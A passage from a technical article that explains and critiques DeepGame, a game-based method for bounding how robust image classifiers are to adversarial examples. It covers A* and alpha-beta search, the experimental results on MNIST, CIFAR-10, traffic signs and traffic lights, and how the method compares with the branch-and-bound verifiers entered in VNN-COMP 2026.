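The estimate adds the distance already covered to the safe radius that the confidence margin guarantees around α′. If the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true total for the best continuation, the first adversarial example to reach the top of the list is the nearest one.

Suppose that in the toy case the margins guarantee half the true remaining distance. The positions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each one step from an error, so their estimates are τ + 0.5τ = 1.5τ. Lowering a value leads away from every error and gives an estimate of 2.5τ. A* expands the two positions at 1.5τ and finds (1, 1), which is an error at a total distance of 2τ. Every other position on the list has an estimate of at least 2.5τ, so the search stops and correctly returns 2τ.

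Under L2, the same sum can overestimate the distance. The estimate for (1, 0) is still 1.5τ, but the adversarial example one step further on is only 1.41τ from the original. Each part of the estimate is correct, but the parts are measured along different directions, so their sum is too large. With nearly exact margins, the estimate approaches 2τ. A second adversarial example might change three other pixels by one step each, at a distance of √3τ, or about 1.73τ. If the margins on the way to it are small, A* reaches it first and returns 1.73τ as the minimum instead of the correct 1.41τ. Because the result is a real adversarial example, its distance is an upper bound, but it is not a lower bound. Wu and colleagues warn that A* with an inadmissible estimate can be used only for upper bounds.

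Replacing x + y with (xᵏ + yᵏ)^(1/k) fixes this, where x is the distance covered and y is the radius guaranteed by the margin. Values move only outwards, so later changes never cancel earlier ones, and the final distance is at least this large. The formula gives x + y for L1 and the larger of x and y for L∞. For L2 it is Pythagoras' theorem, which gives √2τ at (1, 0) when the margin is exact.

The search also works without the margin. In her extension of the game to video, Wu instead adds the same constant, the width of a grid cell, to every position. This doesn't change the order in which A* takes positions from the list, so the search works outwards by distance alone, without using the margins as a guide. It still finds the nearest adversarial grid point under all three measures.

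The lower bound that DeepGame reports before A* finishes comes from the depth of the tree. The search completes one level after another, where level t holds the positions t steps from the original, and reports the distance of the deepest completed level. The paper justifies this by stating that all nodes on a level are equally far from the original image. For outward moves under L1 that is true. Under L2, level 2 of the toy tree contains (2, 0) at 2τ and (1, 1) at 1.41τ. The general pattern, for an image with more than t input values, is:

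| Distance | Nearest position on level t | Farthest position on level t | Lower bound on FMSR if levels 1 to t hold no adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | tτ | tτ | (t + 1)τ |
| L2 | √t · τ | tτ | √(t + 1) · τ |
| L∞ | τ | tτ | τ |

A program that assigns a distance of tτ to level t would report 4τ under L2 after four clean levels, although level 5 could contain an adversarial example at √5τ, about 2.24τ. The bound in the last column is safe and never falls as the search goes deeper, but it grows slowly under L2. Under L∞ it stays at τ until the number of levels searched equals the number of values in the image.

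These figures bound only the distance to adversarial examples on the grid. Certifying an L2 ball around a 784-pixel image requires checking a region that extends 14τ beyond the ball. √(t + 1) does not exceed 14 until level 196, and the first level alone has up to 1,568 positions.

### Alpha-beta pruning for lower bounds on feature robustness

In the competitive game, a lower bound has to account for Player I's resistance. Alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs, finds the best result for both sides while skipping moves that can't change it. Each position where Player I chooses gets a value alpha, the largest result among the features. Each position where Player II chooses gets a value beta, the smallest result among the possible changes. Alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity, and the search updates both as results come back from the ends of the branches.

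If the program examines Background first in the original toy case, naming Background leads to 4τ, so alpha at the root becomes 4τ. The program then examines Sign. Once one line of play there ends at 3τ, Player II has a choice that holds Player I to 3τ or less, so Player I would never start with Sign and the program skips Player II's remaining options. Examining Sign first would save nothing, because its 3τ does not rule out a better result from Background.

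If the result for each feature examined so far is correct, alpha at the root is a lower bound on the game's value, because it is the largest of those results and the remaining features can only raise it. If the program cuts off a branch at a fixed depth and assigns it the value tτ, the L2 error described for A* occurs again. The discrepancy in Theorem 4 also remains, since searching the full single-step game would give 6τ in the version of the toy case without the shortcut, where FFR is 4τ.

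Here too the implementation computes something simpler than the game. Wu and colleagues describe each round of alpha-beta pruning as computing a lower bound on the safe radius of one feature, and the tool then keeps the largest bound. The result is sound if the separate bounds are. A single feature can be enough to establish a lower bound on FFR. For example, once the search has excluded every change of up to three steps within Background, FFR is at least 4τ, whatever happens in Sign. An upper bound is harder to get because it needs an adversarial example in every feature. If one feature has none within d, the upper search produces no bound.

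## What the experiments showed and what later work made of the method

Wu and colleagues tested DeepGame on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). In separate experiments, they used the tool to compute lower and upper bounds on robustness for single images and to attack a thousand images at a time.

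### Bounds on single images

For the maximum safe radius (MSR), the main example is a handwritten 4 from MNIST. After a few rounds, Monte Carlo tree search had found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84, which is an upper bound on the radius, while A* had raised the lower bound to 0.012. Changing eight pixels from black to white gives a distance of about 2.84 (√8 ≈ 2.83), and changing one pixel by three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file gives about 0.012. The upper bound is nearly 240 times the lower one, so the two searches narrow down the true radius very little.

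The paper calls 0.012 a radius of absolute safety, but a search of grid points does not establish that on its own. A margin check would need the Lipschitz constant and the grid step, and the paper gives neither.

Each round of Monte Carlo tree search took minutes. Rounds of A* also took minutes at first, but hours once the tree had grown. To see how the gap between the bounds depends on the number of features, the authors divided the same digit into ten features and let the searches change from two to all ten of them. They allowed ten rounds of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 rounds of A* each time, and the gap widened as the number of features grew. The lower bound stays loose because A* has too many images to process. With all 784 pixels in play, more than 300,000 different images lie two steps from the original, and 1,000 expansions can process only a small fraction of them.

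The example for feature robustness is a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, divided into ten features by saliency. Over three rounds the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75, as the feature that seemed most robust changed from the fourth to the eighth to the ninth. The paper gives the lower bound as 0.48, but it also reports that the lower bound for the fourth feature alone rose from 0.42 to 0.56. That would make 0.56 a lower bound for the whole image, because feature robustness is the maximum over the features. Either way, the upper bound is three to four times the lower bound, a much narrower gap than for the digit. In each of the three most influential features, changing one of the ship's 3,072 values was enough to cause a misclassification. Since a single value can change by at most 1, the MSR of this image is at most 1.

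The third example, a "speed limit 70" sign, has no upper bound. Tree search found no adversarial example in at least one of the ten features, and the authors conclude that this feature is robust and Player I has won. That conclusion is too strong, because the search relies on random sampling. The other search found adversarial examples in each of the five most influential features by altering only one pixel, and in the first of these features an L1 distance of just over 0.79 was enough. Rounds in this game took seconds to minutes for small features and hours for large ones, though with a small search distance the computation always ended within minutes.

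For traffic signs, the paper gives only individual examples. Besides the "speed limit 70" sign, it plots converging bounds for a "keep right" sign and shows several altered signs, including a "speed limit 80" sign that the network classified as a pedestrian crossing. It doesn't report an average distance over the GTSRB test set or the accuracy of the traffic-sign network, though it reports test accuracies of 99.36% for the MNIST network and 78.30% for the CIFAR-10 network.

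### DeepGame as an attack

The largest experiment covers the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per image. It compares DeepGame with five other tools by the average number of pixels each changed to cause a misclassification. Three of the five, L0-TRE, DLV and SafeCV, share authors with DeepGame. The other two are CW, an optimisation-based attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and JSMA, which alters the most influential pixels one at a time.

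| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame needed the fewest pixels on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE did slightly better in a twentieth of the time.

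These figures measure DeepGame's performance as an attack, not as a verifier. They use L0 distance, which the guarantees do not cover. The search was A* with a deliberately inflated estimate of the remaining distance, which steers it towards likely adversarial examples but means it no longer gives a lower bound. The grid step was 1, the coarsest possible, so every changed value was set to 0 or 1. DeepGame did not use Monte Carlo tree search here, although it uses that method to compute upper bounds on single images.

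The settings also leave some doubt about the ranking. DeepGame searched only up to an L0 distance of 30, whereas L0-TRE could go to 100. Each tool's average covers the adversarial examples it found, so an image on which DeepGame found nothing within 30 would drop out of its average but might count as 40 or 50 pixels in a competitor's. DeepGame's standard deviation on MNIST was only 2.48, which suggests that few images came near the limit, but Wu and colleagues give no success rates that would settle the matter. CW ran for at most 100 iterations and took 17 seconds on average, leaving most of the ten minutes unused. JSMA targets one wrong class at a time, and Wu and colleagues ran it against every wrong class. If its average includes the hardest targets, JSMA is at a disadvantage in the comparison with untargeted attacks.

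The paper's most practical result comes from a separate attack on a network that recognises traffic lights. The network had won a public contest held by Nexar, a company that collects dashboard-camera footage, and was more than 90% accurate. Each of its inputs has 37,632 values, and DeepGame changed the network's classification by altering an average of 4.85 of them.

A second run applied Monte Carlo tree search to the same 1,000 images, leaving out those the network already called green and trying to make it classify the rest as green. It succeeded on all 500 remaining images, with an average of 3.23 changes. Any image wrongly classified as green also counts as misclassified under the first run's looser standard, so the first search should have needed no more changes on those images. Its higher average means that either green lights took considerably more changes or the first search often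 failed to find the smallest number of changes needed. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy. Both averages come from real misclassified images, which makes them more convincing evidence than the lower bounds that an accurate network can be fragile.

The authors present this test as a step towards supporting decisions in real time, within seconds. They report no running time for it.

### From pictures to video

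Wu extended the game to video in her thesis, with a tool called DeepVideo. She did this because a car's camera records a road sign over many frames as the car approaches, and video can have faults that a still picture can't, such as lost or repeated frames.

DeepVideo works on optical flow, which describes how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Player I chooses one of the flows in the sequence, and Player II alters values inside it. The MSR is then the smallest change to the flows that makes the network misclassify the video. The test clips show sports such as hammer throwing, gymnastics and football juggling. Another experiment involves changes in brightness.

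The lower bound still comes from A*, but a gradient-based search replaces Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound. This matters because computing a gradient, which shows how the network's output responds to small changes in each input value, normally requires access to the network's internals. The image version could find its adversarial examples just by running the network.

### What the method needs to know about a network

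A central argument for DeepGame is that it needs little information about the network. Other researchers had already computed the MSR by translating an entire network into constraints for a solver, but Wu and colleagues argue that such methods need the architecture and every trained weight, while theirs needs only a Lipschitz constant and the ability to run the network. They also claim that Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN, which calculate a safe region in one pass through the layers, can't improve the bound they produce, whereas DeepGame keeps improving both of its bounds for as long as it runs.

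The first argument is true of the search itself, but the search needs a Lipschitz constant. Fast-Lip and CROWN, two of the tools recommended in the paper for obtaining one, require the network's weights, as the paper notes. The argument would hold best if a manufacturer published a certified constant and kept its network secret. An outside tester could then check the margins without seeing the weights, though the number of grid points would be just as large.

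The second argument has aged badly, because later researchers found a way to improve CROWN's bounds.

### The verifiers that lead in 2026

Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verification tools on common problems. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a time limit and a property that should hold throughout the region. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers released the final test problems.

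*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, and DeepGame is not among them. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, won with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, followed by PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

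The leading tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation carries straight-line limits like CROWN's through the network for the whole input region at once. If the limits show that the correct class always scores highest, the proof is complete. If they are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem in two, often according to whether a particular ReLU unit passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing that unit's behaviour tightens the limits in each half, so further splitting gives the steady improvement that CROWN alone lacked. The tool keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

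DeepGame's tree grows with the number of input values, and each position in it is a single image. In branch and bound, every position stands for infinitely many inputs, so one successful calculation can rule out a whole region. The worst case is still exponential, this time in the number of units to split, but good limits often settle a problem after few splits. The results of α,β-CROWN on five groups of problems show the range:

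| Problems | Parameters in the network | Number | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

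For comparison, the layer sizes that Wu and colleagues list imply roughly 0.3 million parameters for their MNIST network and 1.1 million for their CIFAR-10 network, if the convolutions use no padding. The VGG-16 problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Network size alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller than VGG-16, but they use binary weights, and no tool in the competition proved any of their 45 problems.

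Current tools can also produce the statistics that DeepGame's experiments lack. One group of competition problems comes from six networks whose training was designed to make proofs easier. Before the contest, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.54% of the images correctly, and for 66.04% of the images it was also provably safe against any change of up to 2/255 in every value at once. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer.

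Verifiers in the competition decide whether a given region is safe, a narrower problem than DeepGame's, which is to find how far safety extends. A verifier can approximate that distance by repeatedly halving the search interval. If the distance to the nearest adversarial example is between 0 and 0.1, ten yes-or-no answers determine it to within 0.0001. If a timeout interrupts the search, the last proof and the last counterexample still give a lower and an upper bound.

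Most image problems in the competition use L∞ distance, while DeepGame's bounds for the handwritten 4 use L2. If no pixel may change by more than 0.012, the permitted images include every image within an L2 distance of 0.012. A proof for that L∞ region would cover everything within DeepGame's lower bound for the 4, including the gaps between grid points. It would also cover images outside that bound, such as those in which all 784 pixels shift by 0.012, which are about 0.34 away in L2.

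Proofs by these tools depend on correct software. Ladner and colleagues record 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from the winner. They name a long-term goal of having tools supply proofs that others can check.

One entrant, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box, much as DeepGame does. It spreads sample points over the region and refines the most promising ones. It finished twelfth, and its results fit the difficulty DeepGame had with large inputs. It solved all 32 problems in a group with two input values and all 60 in a group with four, but only 4 of 100 in a group with 5,376. Those four were counterexamples, and no tool found more than six in that group, so sampling was still a fair way to find errors. It could not establish safety there, and even where SobolBox reports a region safe, its developer describes the verdict as highly probable rather than proven.

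### Tree search inside a verifier

Monte Carlo tree search has meanwhile returned to verification in a different role. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, use it to decide which part of a split problem to examine next. Their tool, ABONN, gives each undecided part a score:

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLU units, and p is the verifier's estimate of how far the part is from violating the property. An undecided part has a negative p, and dividing by p_min, the lowest such value, scales it to at most 1. The weight λ is 0.5. A high score means a counterexample seems likely. The search usually follows the highest scores but sometimes visits neglected branches, as DeepGame's selection rule does.

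In a small example from the ABONN paper, the first split leaves two parts with estimates of −2.52 and −2.65. Ordinary branch and bound examines both in turn. ABONN examines the part with −2.65 first, finds a real counterexample within it and makes two fewer calls to the verifier. If no counterexample exists, ABONN eventually visits every part, which proves that there is none. It doesn't play random games to the end, so it combines the upper and lower searches that DeepGame runs separately.

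Fukuda and colleagues compared three verifiers on 552 robustness problems from five networks with 512 to 6,756 neurons, allowing 1,000 seconds for each problem. ABONN solved 397, α,β-CROWN 249 and a plain breadth-first version 230. Nearly all of ABONN's advantage over α,β-CROWN came from the three CIFAR-10 networks, where it solved 248 of 336 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 110. On the two MNIST networks, the breadth-first version solved the most, with 154 of 216, followed by ABONN with 149 and α,β-CROWN with 139. They list an eight-core processor and no graphics card, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, since its developers designed it for graphics processors. The comparison with the breadth-first version is fairer, because it and ABONN use the same underlying verifier and the same rule for choosing which unit to split.

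Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, who co-wrote ABONN, entered the 2026 competition with a tool called ACT, which combines tree search of this kind with several other techniques. ACT entered about half of the problem groups and finished tenth with 650.3 points. It came first in one group, small vision transformers, with proofs for all 200 problems compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The proposers of that group had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example, and they warn that incorrect proofs could go unnoticed there. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers in other groups, so its lead on the transformers needs independent confirmation.
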